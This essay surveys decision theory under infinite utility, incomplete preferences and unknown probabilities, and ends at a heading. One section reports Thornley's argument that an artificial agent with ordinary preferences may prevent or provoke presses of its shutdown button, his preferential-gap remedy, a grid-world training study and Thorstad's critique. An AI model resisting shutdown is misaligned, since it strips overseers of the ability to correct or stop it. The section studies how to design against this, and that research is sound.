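Another approach replaces ∞ with a number system that has many infinite values. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, each of which can be written as an infinite sequence of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. Arithmetic works term by term, so 2ω is 2, 4, 6, … and 1/ω is the infinitesimal 1, 1/2, 1/3, ….

Two sequences stand for the same number if they agree at a "large" set of places. A free ultrafilter is a choice of which sets are large, subject to these rules:

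- A set that leaves out only finitely many places is large.
- Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets.

Many ultrafilters satisfy these rules, but nobody can specify one completely. The proof that they exist relies on the axiom of choice.

To add up an infinite series, Ord takes the sequence of its running totals as the answer. In the St. Petersburg game, each toss contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the running totals are 1, 2, 3, … and the game is worth ω. With one unit added to every payoff, the tosses contribute 3/2, 5/4, 9/8 and so on. The total after n tosses is n + 1 − 1/2^n, which makes the improved game worth

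ω + 1 − 1/2^ω.

This is worth 1 more than the original, minus an infinitesimal that one can round off. A one-in-a-billion chance of playing the St. Petersburg game is now worth a billionth of ω, rather than as much as playing for certain.

But these values depend on the order of the terms, even though the game stays the same, as with Nover and Hájek's dropped cards. Ord prefers to go through the utility levels 1, 2, 3, … and add what each contributes. Levels 2, 4, 8, … contribute 1 each and the others contribute nothing, so the running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, … and the game is worth log₂ω, rounded down. This value is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω.

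Adding up payoffs by utility level can even violate dominance. The improved game pays 3, 5, 9, …, so each of its payoffs enters the sum one level later. At level 8, the original game's total is 3, while the improved game's is only 3/2 + 5/4 = 2.75. The improved game is behind at every power of two from 4 upward and ahead at the levels in between. If the powers of two form a large set, it is therefore infinitesimally worse than the original, even though it always pays one unit more. Ord similarly acknowledges that one can't use this method to show cleanly that doubling every payoff doubles a gamble's value. He suggests adding up payoffs along a line of probability instead, from worst to best, much as Meacham and Wilkinson do. The improved game then ranks above the original.

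Some values depend on the ultrafilter even when the order is fixed. Suppose a player wins n·2^n if the first heads comes on an odd toss n, and loses the same amount if n is even. The game's expectation is 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, with running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. If the odd places form a large set, the expectation equals ω/2 + 1/2. Otherwise the even places form a large set, and the expectation equals −ω/2. Whether the game is infinitely good or infinitely bad therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter, which nobody can fully describe.

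Ord responds by treating a comparison as settled only if it holds for every ultrafilter. This leaves open whether the game is better than nothing, though raising one of the terms by 7 still makes it better by exactly 7. As Ord points out, this gives the same ranking as an overtaking criterion, which ranks one sum above another if its running total is ahead from some point onwards. The hyperreals can therefore be used to measure how much better one option is, but the much simpler overtaking rule leads to the same choices.

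### Surreal utilities

Chen and Rubio use John Conway's surreal numbers, which are built by placing each new number between two sets of earlier ones. Zero has nothing on either side, 1 has 0 to its left, and ω has all the whole numbers to its left. The system includes the real numbers and infinitesimals, and the usual laws of arithmetic hold, so ω − ω = 0. If the infinite prize is worth ω, the three coin tosses are worth ω/2 + 5,000, ω/2 and ω/2 − 5,000. A 90 per cent chance of infinite reward with a 10 per cent chance of infinite punishment is worth 0.8ω.

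Unlike Bartha, they keep a version of continuity by letting probabilities be surreal too. If salvation is worth ω and $1 is worth 1, a 1/ω chance of salvation is as good as $1. They defend such probabilities with the example of Rene, who is offered a free ticket in a fair lottery with a $10 prize and one ticket for every whole number. She would rather have the ticket than not, but she wouldn't pay even the smallest amount for it. Her chance of winning must then be positive but smaller than every positive real number.

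Under this approach, wagering outright is better than letting a coin toss decide whether to wager, as it should be. But for someone who assigns God's existence an infinitesimal probability, the wager may have only a modest finite value. Chen and Rubio conclude that the argument is mathematically coherent but does not compel everyone to lead a religious life regardless of how confident they are that God exists. Their theory covers only finitely many states, so it does not apply to the St. Petersburg game.

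### Goods that take absolute priority

Lists of ordinary numbers can also represent infinite value. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent who satisfies every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except continuity still maximizes expected utility, but her utilities may be lists. She compares options by the expected value of the first entry, moves to the second only if the first are equal, and so on. These utilities are called lexicographic because words are alphabetized the same way. The rule is the same as MEU when the lists have only one entry.

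Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a condition under which two entries are enough. Their Safety First axiom concerns a disaster so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. If continuity holds among the safe gambles, one can give each safe outcome the utility (0, u) and the disaster (−1, 0). A gamble with a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a safe outcome of u = 100 otherwise scores (−0.01, 99). One with a 2 per cent chance of disaster and u = 1,000 otherwise scores (−0.02, 980), which is worse because its first entry is lower, despite the much larger second entry.

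They extend this to an agent who makes a series of choices, with events happening along the way. Their further axiom, memorylessness, requires that past events make no difference to how she ranks possible futures, except that some events end the process and make all futures equally good. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)·u(τ),

where r(e) is a list of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix that plays the part of a discount factor. The matrix never lets a lower-priority entry affect a higher one.

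With finitely many states and actions and enough discounting, Shakerinava and colleagues' rule always has a fixed, non-random policy that is best from every starting point, as ordinary reward maximization does. A common alternative, maximizing reward subject to a cap on expected harm, can require random choices, and its best policy can depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the capped rule's violation of independence, which their rule satisfies.

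Their motivation is partly AI safety, where a designer might want one requirement to take priority over everything else. They admit that the theory suits only goals that nobody would trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon. The difficulty seems worse than that, because two realistic options almost always differ at least slightly in their risk of disaster, and whenever they do, the second entry has no influence on the choice.

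### A gamble better than all its outcomes

Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that no number system can solve the St. Petersburg problem. In their example, Lin values every extra dollar equally, maximizes expected value when there are finitely many outcomes, and respects dominance. She considers a St. Petersburg ticket that pays in dollars.

1. If the game stopped after n tosses and paid nothing when no heads had come up, it would be worth n dollars. The full game dominates this one, so it is worth more than n dollars, for every n.
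2. The full game always pays a finite amount. Anything worth more than every finite amount therefore dominates the ticket, whether it is infinite wealth, a priceless painting or true love.
3. Any guaranteed outcome is either no better than some finite sum, and so worse than the ticket, or better than every finite sum, and so better than the ticket.

Nothing Lin could have for certain is exactly as good as the ticket. The argument doesn't depend on what sort of number a utility is, so it applies to hyperreal and surreal utilities as much as to ∞.

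Lin also violates what Russell and Isaacs call the countable sure-thing principle. Suppose we divide the states into a finite or countably infinite list of events, each with positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given each event, the principle requires that B be at least as good overall, and strictly better if it is strictly better given at least one event. Restricted to finite lists, this amounts to Savage's principle. Suppose Lin is offered two St. Petersburg tickets, A and B, which use separate coins. However A's coin lands, A is worth a finite sum, so B is better given every possible result. The principle then implies that B is better overall, but the same reasoning about B's coin implies that A is better, and they can't each be better than the other.

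This costs her money. Lin holds A, and a stranger across town offers her B plus $100 for it. The taxi costs $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid out $16. A is worth more than $116 to her, so she keeps it and has wasted the $50 fare. She would have done the same whatever B had paid out.

A sophisticated chooser would foresee this and stay at home, but she has trouble with another case. The stranger is now coming to her, will tell her A's prize, and will then offer B in exchange for A plus $100. She knows she will accept, whatever the prize is. Beforehand, she would rather lose $50 than end up with B and $100 less, so she pays $50 to cancel the meeting. She could have let the meeting go ahead and kept A without paying anything.

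The usual replies are that Lin could make a plan and stick to it, or that her earlier and later choices don't have to fit together. But Russell and Isaacs point out that these replies work equally well for someone who violates Savage's finite principle. If someone accepts the finite principle because violating it leads to wasted money and refused information, they have the same reason to accept the countable version. I think this is right, though it doesn't apply to someone who was never persuaded by those arguments in the finite case.

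### The case for bounded utility, and against it

The countable principle doesn't rule out infinite goods. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that complete and transitive preferences satisfy the corresponding version of independence exactly when lexicographic utilities with bounded entries can represent them. These utilities are ordered lists of numbers, which may be infinitely long. If the preferences are also continuous, each utility is a single bounded number.

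Pascal's salvation can therefore be infinitely better than anything on earth. But the principle excludes an endless series of options in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some baseline, and an endless series of heavens, each infinitely better than the last. This argument for limiting utility is stronger than the complaint that infinite expectations are awkward to work with, because it starts from principles that many people accept for finite gambles.

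Many decision theorists have adopted bounded utility because a single ∞ makes it impossible to compare gambles with infinite expectations. Ord replies that hyperreal values can distinguish these gambles, so there is no need to change how we rank finite options. His reply weakens that reason for bounding utility, but it does not answer Russell and Isaacs's argument. Freeman Dyson, for example, suggested that life could last forever on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for exponentially longer periods. Ord puts the value of such a future on the order of the logarithm of ω, roughly the value he gives to a St. Petersburg ticket. An agent might then trade an infinite future for a ticket that is certain to give her something finite.

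Ord recognizes the problem, and his best guess is that we must give up the principle that a gamble is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, argues directly that bounded utility is implausible. Consider two options that depend on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One happy person, with an extra chocolate bar | n people live happy lives and 99n die painlessly as babies |
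| No chocolate | The same person, without the bar | All 100n people live happy lives |

If there is a limit to how much utility happy lives can add, then for some n, the first n lives come so close to it that the other 99n add less than the chocolate bar does. MEU then recommends the chocolate. Goodsell finds this ridiculous, and it is hard to disagree. Russell and Isaacs also find such cases compelling, especially those about saving large numbers of people, and conclude that they are not sure what to think. Allowing lexicographic utilities doesn't help, since nobody thinks that one life is infinitely better than another.

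Goodsell therefore keeps unbounded utility and gives up the countable sure-thing principle. The conflict appears in two games played on the same coin tosses: the St. Petersburg game, and the same game starting from the second toss. Suppose that, after the first toss, it takes n more tosses to get heads. The later game pays 2^n. The ordinary game pays 2 if the first toss was heads and 2^(n+1) if it was tails, which averages 2^n + 1. The ordinary game is therefore better by one unit for every n, yet both games offer the same chances of the same payoffs.

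Goodsell's theory, which also appeared as *Decision theory unbound* (2024), treats the two games as equally good. It keeps completeness, transitivity, stochastic dominance and Savage's finite sure-thing principle, which Goodsell proves are consistent with unbounded utility. The proof mainly works by replacing every payoff above some limit t with t, and every payoff below −t with −t. One gamble is at least as good as another if, with payoffs capped this way, its expected utility is at least as high for all sufficiently large t. This leaves some pairs of gambles unranked, and the full proof uses an ultrafilter to rank them.

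The proof answers the charge that unbounded utility is incoherent, but it gives no reason to obey the finite principle and not the countable one, when the arguments about wasted money and refused information support both. Goodsell's theory also guarantees MEU only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. A game that pays n with probability 1/2^n has an expected utility of exactly 2 and isn't paradoxical. But capping its payoffs at any t brings the expectation below 2, so the ranking in the proof puts the game below a guaranteed payoff of 2. Goodsell shows that the theory's axioms permit both this verdict and the usual one, that the two are equally good. He thinks we should doubt the usual verdict, since the natural argument for it relies on the countable principle.

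## Incomplete preferences: choosing with many utility functions

Several of the theories above leave some infinite gambles unranked, but ordinary options can be just as hard to rank. Suppose someone is choosing between a career in the army and one in the priesthood, and after long thought she prefers neither to the other. The army then raises its pay offer slightly. She prefers the new army offer to the original one but still doesn't prefer it to the priesthood.

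This is the small-improvement argument against completeness. If she had valued the two careers equally, anything better than one would have been better than the other, and the raise would have settled her choice. It didn't, so she wasn't indifferent between them but had what decision theorists call a preferential gap. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2014) gives a more trivial example, in which someone who can't choose between bowling and a picnic needn't prefer bowling just because the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents.

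A defender of MEU can reply that the person choosing does rank the careers but doesn't know her own ranking. She could then give each possible ranking a probability and maximize expected utility as usual. This reply may be right about some hard choices, but it is less plausible when she already knows everything about the two careers that matters to her.

Bales and colleagues add that completeness is too demanding for finite minds, because there are infinitely many outcomes to rank. Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that a preference is only a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. This resolves the worry about infinity but doesn't help with the careers, since the person choosing between them has already compared them.

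### A set of utility functions

A single utility function can't represent a gap in preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that allows gaps.

In one of Aumann's examples, an agent compares a cup of cocoa with a lottery between coffee and tea. She prefers the cocoa if coffee is likely and the lottery if coffee is unlikely, but in between she prefers neither. Suppose this middle range runs from a 30 per cent to a 60 per cent chance of coffee. If coffee has a utility of 0 and tea 1, the lotteries in this range have expected utilities from 0.7 down to 0.4, so her preferences fit any utility for cocoa between 0.4 and 0.7.

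One can represent her by the set of all the utility functions that fit:

U = {u : if she prefers A to B, then EU_u(A) > EU_u(B); if she is indifferent, then EU_u(A) = EU_u(B)},

where EU_u is expected utility calculated with u. The first condition works in only one direction, since a higher number under one function doesn't show that she has a preference. If her gap narrowed to a single chance of coffee, only one utility for cocoa would fit. With no gaps at all, U has one member, apart from changes of zero and unit, and she is an ordinary maximizer of expected utility.

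One of the 1962 theorems was false as stated. Aumann (1964) corrected it by adding conditions, for example that a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, later proved that a set of utility functions can represent any preferences that satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, meaning that A is at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility. Their theorem covers any finite list of prizes and some infinite ones.

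### Four rules for choosing

A set of utility functions doesn't by itself determine what an agent should do when the functions rank her options differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four rules, each specifying when she may choose option A.

- E-admissibility: some u in U gives A the highest expected utility. That is, there is a u such that EU_u(A) ≥ EU_u(B) for every available B. Isaac Levi named this rule in 1974, and Caspar Hare calls it prospectism.
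- Maximality: no other option beats A under every function. That is, for every available B there is a u, which may differ from one B to the next, such that EU_u(A) ≥ EU_u(B). Aumann suggested this rule.
- Interval dominance: A's best score is at least as high as every other option's worst score. That is, max EU_u(A) ≥ min EU_u(B) for every available B, taking the maximum and the minimum over U.
- Deferentialism, also from Hare: first rescale the functions so that they all give one chosen outcome a utility of 1 and another a utility of 0. The agent may then use a different function in each state, and may choose A if some combination of this kind gives A the highest expected utility.

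When U has one member, all four amount to MEU. They are therefore conservative extensions, since MEU gives no verdict for an agent with gaps. (The same rules can also serve someone who has a set of probability functions.)

To see the rules disagree, suppose the agent could also become an army chaplain, and that two utility functions fit her preferences.

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 10 | 1 |
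| Army chaplain | 4 | 4 |
| Priest | 1 | 10 |

E-admissibility permits soldier and priest but not chaplain, because neither u₁ nor u₂ ranks chaplain first. Maximality permits all three, because chaplain beats priest under u₁ and soldier under u₂. U as defined above would also include every weighted average of u₁ and u₂, but chaplain doesn't come first under any of those either. Deferentialism therefore forbids chaplain too, because using u₁ in some states and u₂ in others amounts to averaging them when each career is certain.

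Maximality's permission to become a chaplain looks doubtful if the agent can toss a coin to decide between soldier and priest. The toss has an expected utility of 5.5 under both utility functions, while becoming a chaplain has only 4. So if the toss counts as an option, maximality rules out becoming a chaplain.

Interval dominance also permits all three careers, but it is too permissive. A fourth option, the same soldier's post at lower pay, might score 9 under u₁ and 0 under u₂. Both functions rank it below the better-paid post, yet the rule permits it because its best score, 9, is higher than the worst score of every alternative. The verdict also depends on the unit of utility. If all the u₁ scores are divided by ten, the lower-paid post scores at most 0.9 and the better-paid one at least 1, so the rule now forbids the lower-paid post. E-admissibility and maximality avoid this problem because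 they compare scores only within a single function.

### The dollar and the two boxes

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raises a harder question about gaps in preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between prizes A and B, and would still have none if a dollar were added to either one. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which prize goes in the left box and which in the right, then adds a dollar to the right box. The agent knows where the dollar is but not which prize is in which box, and she may take one box.

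| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A and $1 | B and $1 |
| Take the left box | B | A |

E-admissibility and maximality both require her to take the right box. Suppose u₁ gives A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 0, u₂ reverses these, and the dollar adds 1 under both. Under u₁, the right box has an expected utility of ½·11 + ½·1 = 6 and the left box has ½·0 + ½·10 = 5. The totals under u₂ are the same. Whatever utilities the prizes have, each box gives an even chance of each prize, so the right box is better by the value of the added dollar.

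Deferentialism permits either box. If A is in the right box, she may use u₂, under which the left box is worth 10 and the right box 1. If B is in the right box, she may use u₁, and the scores are again 10 and 1. (This assumes that the functions already share a scale.)

Hare offers two arguments for taking the dollar. One is that the dollar is a reason to take the right box, and she knows of no reason to take the left. The other compares the case with a simpler one, in which a single box contains A or B and she can take it with or without an extra dollar. In the simpler case, she obviously ought to take the dollar. The two cases offer the same chances of the same outcomes, so if those chances determine what she may do, she ought to take the right box in the original case too.

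But she knows that, whichever way the coin fell, she would have no preference between the boxes if she could look inside them. Bales and colleagues turn this thought into a principle, Competitiveness, on which an act is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Taking the left box satisfies this condition, but taking the single box without the dollar does not, because its outcome is worse in both states.

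They also answer both of Hare's arguments. They say the dollar is a reason only if other things are equal, and the agent knows they won't be. To show that counting reasons separately can mislead, they imagine two boxes that give the same chances of a voucher for a suit shop, a voucher for a casual clothes shop and a free suit. The right box also contains a dollar. But only the left box can combine the suit with the casual voucher, which the agent wants far more than anything else on offer, so she should take it. This is a fair objection to Hare's argument about reasons, but it doesn't count against E-admissibility, which can give weight to that combination.

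They reply to the comparison with a single box that the dollar is worth taking there whatever the odds. If a die decides the contents, and the box holds A with probability 1/6 and B with probability 5/6, she should still take the dollar. With two boxes and the same die, the right box holds A with probability 1/6 and the left box holds A with probability 5/6, and E-admissibility then permits either. Bales and colleagues find this mismatch surprising. But a supporter of E-admissibility can explain it, because the left box now offers a better chance of A, and it is only when the chances are equal that there is nothing to weigh against the dollar.

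We can also argue for taking the dollar without using utility functions. A ticket could entitle you to whatever prize is in the right box, but not the dollar. The right box is better than this ticket in both states. The ticket gives the same even chance of A or B as the left box, so by stochastic equivalence the two are equally good. The right box must therefore be better than the left. Bales and colleagues acknowledge that Competitiveness is hard to combine with the view that options with the same chances of each prize are equally desirable.

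Giving up that view seems a serious drawback here, where there are only four outcomes and none of the infinite sums that caused problems for it earlier. The argument for permitting either box also treats a gap in each state too much like indifference. If she were indifferent in both states, neither box would be better overall, but a gap leaves open how the gains and losses compare. *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that no decision theory for such preferences can jointly satisfy a handful of independently plausible constraints, so every rule will probably have some drawback of this kind.

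### A money pump for gaps

An agent with incomplete preferences may also lose money over several choices. Let A be the army post, A⁻ the same post at slightly lower pay, and B the priesthood. She prefers A to A⁻ but has no preference between A and B or between A⁻ and B.

1. She holds A, and someone offers her B for it. She doesn't prefer A, so she may accept.
2. She now holds B, and the same person offers her A⁻ for it. She doesn't prefer B, so she may accept again.

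She ends up with A⁻ when she could have kept A. But nothing forced her to make either trade, and she might have stopped at B. Gustafsson also argues that a careful agent would refuse the first trade, since it can't lead to anything she prefers to A and might lead to something worse. He therefore designs a sequence that turns such caution against her. Let A⁻⁻ be slightly worse than A⁻, and B⁻ slightly worse than B, with gaps between every version of A and every version of B. She knows the whole sequence in advance:

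1. Take A⁻ and stop, or go on.
2. Take A⁻⁻ and stop, or go on.
3. Take B and stop, or go on.
4. Choose between A and B⁻.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards from step 4, where she might pick either option. Going on at step 3 could therefore leave her with B⁻, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to B, so she would take B. At step 2 she would then be choosing between A⁻⁻ and B, and might pick either. Going on at step 1 could therefore leave her with A⁻⁻, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to A⁻. So she takes A⁻, although she could have had A by going on three times and then choosing it.

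The argument relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which says that only the options still open to an agent bear on what it is rational for her to choose. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* drops this principle. Under Petersen's rule, an agent first finds the plans that are acceptable given her preferences, then rules out any that are worse than a plan she could have followed earlier. After trading A for B, she refuses A⁻ because she turned down A. In the longer sequence, if she turns down B at step 3, she won't take B⁻ at step 4. After turning down A⁻, she also won't take A⁻⁻ at step 2. Going on at step 1 can therefore lead only to A or B, so she avoids the loss.

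Petersen proves that when agents who follow this rule know what each choice will lead to, they never end up with something worse than they could have had. Under uncertainty, the result still holds for sophisticated choosers, and it holds for naive choosers if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. Resolute choosers avoid such losses by keeping to their plans.

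Gustafsson objects that once A is no longer available, having turned it down is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect the choice between B and A⁻. But Petersen's rule never requires the agent to choose against her preferences. It guides her only when they don't settle the choice, and she may as well then choose in a way that protects her. The rule doesn't establish that taking A⁻ at that point would be irrational, and Gustafsson can still ask which of her choices would be at fault if she ignored the rule. Still, the rule shows that someone with incomplete preferences need not be exploitable. *There are no coherence theorems* makes the related point that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, since they depend on substantive assumptions that might be false.

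The rule also does better than the simpler rule of refusing every trade for something one doesn't prefer. An agent following the simpler rule would keep A when offered B, and so would miss the chance to exchange B for an improved version of A. *Why Not Subagents* argues that avoiding such dominated strategies implies maximizing utility, but critics reply that the argument considers only short-sighted rules like the simpler one.

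Another worry is that an agent who keeps using Petersen's rule may come to act as if her preferences were complete. Petersen compares her to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this merely moves all the narrowing of her options to the first step. For options she couldn't foresee, Petersen proves only that the narrowing has a limit.

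### Artificial agents and shutdown

Petersen wanted to support the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for designing artificial agents that don't resist being shut down. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley considers an agent that can affect the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. Thornley's assumptions include transitivity, backward induction, and that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, Thornley proves that the agent will prevent the pressing if it prefers what would happen without shutdown, and cause it if it prefers what would happen after shutdown. Thornley's remedy is to leave a gap in the agent's preferences, so that it has preferences only between courses of events of the same length.

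In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The training rewards an agent for choosing at random between the available game lengths and for collecting as many coins as it can within whichever length occurs. Thorstad reports that the agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

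Thorstad's main objection is that the agent performs worse. In one example, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses the button, which adds three more and lets it collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but Cullen's agent presses it only about half the time, and would do the same however many coins the longer game offered. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. That person ignores how not paying affects his chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores its influence on how long the game lasts.

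Thorstad also doubts that the remedy is needed to prevent catastrophe. A dog may prefer to eat something he has found and still drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent that prefers to keep running may change its mind when people ask it to stop, because their request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous or because it cares about their wishes. This requires the agent to have suitable beliefs and values, whereas Thornley's proposal is meant to work even in agents that lack them. So the more likely an agent that prefers to keep running is to ignore the request, the more lost performance is worth accepting.

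## Unknown probabilities: maxmin expected utility and its relatives

An agent with definite values may still have too little evidence to settle on one probability function. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion the agent doesn't know. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent considers two separate choices, between f₁ and f₂ and between f₃ and f₄.

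| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| f₃ | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| f₄ | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer f₁ to f₂ and f₄ to f₃, but no single probability function fits both preferences. Let r, b and y be the agent's probabilities for the three colours, and suppose she maximizes expected utility and prefers $100 to nothing. Then preferring f₁ to f₂ means that r > b, while preferring f₄ to f₃ means that b + y > r + y, and so b > r. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two choices differ only in the yellow column, where the acts in each pair pay the same.

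A defender of MEU can call these preferences a mistake, on the grounds that nothing favours black over yellow, so the agent should give each a probability of 1/3 and be indifferent in both choices. But this treats knowing that a third of the balls are red the same as knowing nothing about how many are black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin about three tennis matches. The bettor knows that the players in the first match are evenly matched, knows nothing about the players in the second, and knows that one player in the third is much better but not which one. By symmetry each player gets a probability of 1/2 in every match, yet it seems reasonable to bet only on the first.

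### Judging an act by its lowest expected utility

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that uses a set C of probability functions. An act's value is its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min EU_p(f), over all p in C.

For the urn, let C contain every function with r = 1/3, so that b can be anything from 0 to 2/3. If $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0, f₁ scores 1/3 and f₄ scores 2/3 under every function. The minimum for f₂ is 0, when there are no black balls, and the minimum for f₃ is 1/3, when there are no yellow balls. The rule therefore prefers f₁ to f₂ and f₄ to f₃, which are the usual preferences. If C has only one member, the minimum is that member's expected utility, and the rule is MEU.

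The axioms concern acts that yield a lottery with known chances in each state, so two acts can be mixed state by state. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness, transitivity, continuity and a form of dominance. They weaken independence to certainty-independence, which applies only when both acts are mixed with a constant act, one that yields the same lottery in every state. They add uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.

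The urn shows why the two changes belong together. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a value of 0. Suppose a fair coin decides which colour the agent bets on. She now has a 1/2 chance of $100 if the ball is black or yellow. Her overall chance is 1/3 whatever the proportions, so this mixture is worth 1/3. Full independence would forbid this, because mixing two equally good bets could not produce anything better. Mixing a bet with a constant act does not protect her against the unknown proportions in this way, so independence can still hold there.

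The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function and some closed, convex set C represent them by the maxmin rule. Convex means that C contains every weighted average of its members, and adding these averages never changes the minimum expected utility. C is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts. If the preferences also satisfy full independence, C can have only one member.

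The theorem derives the set C from the agent's preferences, so C may reflect her caution as well as her evidence. Another agent with the same information about the urn might act as though at least ten balls were black and at least ten yellow. The theorem is therefore a weak argument that ignorance justifies caution, for the same reason that Savage's theorem is a weak argument for MEU.

One can also read the maxmin rule as a way to complete an incomplete ranking. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses one set of probability functions to define two rankings. Choosing f over g is "objectively rational" if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every function, and "subjectively rational" if f's minimum expected utility is at least as high as g's. The first ranking leaves red and black uncompared, as E-admissibility and maximality do when applied to probabilities. The maxmin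 rule ranks red above black, but it requires an argument for pessimism that the first ranking does not.

The pessimism can be extreme. The rule values the bet on black at 0, so an agent who follows it is indifferent between the bet and nothing, and would rather have one cent than the bet, although the bet can't lose and might win $100.

### Less pessimistic rules

One remedy is to average the lowest and highest expected utilities, giving the highest a weight of α. In the urn example, this rule produces Ellsberg's preferences when α is below 1/2, reverses them when α is above 1/2, and leaves the agent indifferent when α is exactly 1/2. Another remedy is to average the lowest expected utility with the expected utility under the agent's best estimate, giving the latter more weight the more confident she is in that estimate. If she is fully confident, this rule is the same as maximum expected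 utility, even if the set of probability functions is large. Gärdenfors and Sahlin instead discard the probability functions that fall below some level of reliability and apply the maxmin rule to the rest.

Choquet expected utility replaces probability with a capacity v. This function gives 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain one, and never a lower number to a larger event, but its values need not add up. Arrange an act's events from worst to best, so that E₁ yields the lowest utility u₁ and Eₙ the highest, uₙ. The act's value is

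CEU(f) = u₁ + Σ v(Eᵢ or … or Eₙ)·(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), for i from 2 to n.

If v is additive, this is ordinary expected utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, v is 1/3 for red, 1/9 for black, 1/9 for yellow, 2/3 for black or yellow, and 4/9 for red or yellow. The weight on black or yellow is greater than the sum of the weights on black and on yellow, which is how the capacity represents caution about each color.

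The Choquet and maxmin rules coincide when v is convex, meaning that

v(E) + v(F) ≤ v(E and F) + v(E or F)

for all events. The matching set C contains every probability function that gives each event at least its weight under v. If red or black also has a weight of 4/9, the capacity in the example is convex, and its set is the one for an urn with at least ten black and ten yellow balls. But many sets C do not come from any capacity in this way, and a capacity that isn't convex can represent attraction to uncertainty.

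The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, gives each probability function p in the set a weight μ(p), with the weights adding up to 1:

V(f) = Σ μ(p)·φ(EU_p(f)).

If φ is a straight line, the agent in effect averages the probability functions and maximizes expected utility. If φ flattens as its input rises, she dislikes acts whose expected utility varies across the set, and as the curvature increases she approaches the maxmin rule. The drawback is that she needs probabilities for the possible probabilities. Someone who has these could combine them into one probability for black, so defenders of the model have to explain why she should not.

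Variational preferences, from Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini in 2006, use a penalty c(p) instead:

V(f) = min [EU_p(f) + c(p)], over all p.

The less seriously the agent takes a probability function p, the larger the penalty on p. If the penalty is zero for functions inside C and infinite for those outside, the result is the maxmin rule. If only one function has a finite penalty, the result is MEU.

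The table compares these rules on the urn. The weighted average uses α = 1/4. The smooth model gives equal weight to "all sixty are black" and "all sixty are yellow", uses the square root as φ, and converts the result back into utility. The variational penalty is half the distance between b and 1/3.

| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst and best case | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
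| Choquet | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Smooth | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.62 | 2/3 |
| Variational | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

All of these rules favour f₁ and f₄, so the urn example can't settle which is right, but they differ in other ways. Doubling every utility never changes a choice under the maxmin rule, but it can under a variational rule. With a variational penalty of 3/2 times the distance, the agent is indifferent between red and black when the prize is worth 1. When it is worth 2, red scores 2/3 and black only 1/2, because the drop in expected utility from an unlikely proportion of black balls now exceeds the penalty on that proportion. A fixed penalty therefore makes sense only if the unit of utility is fixed too.

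### Binmore's case for equal weights

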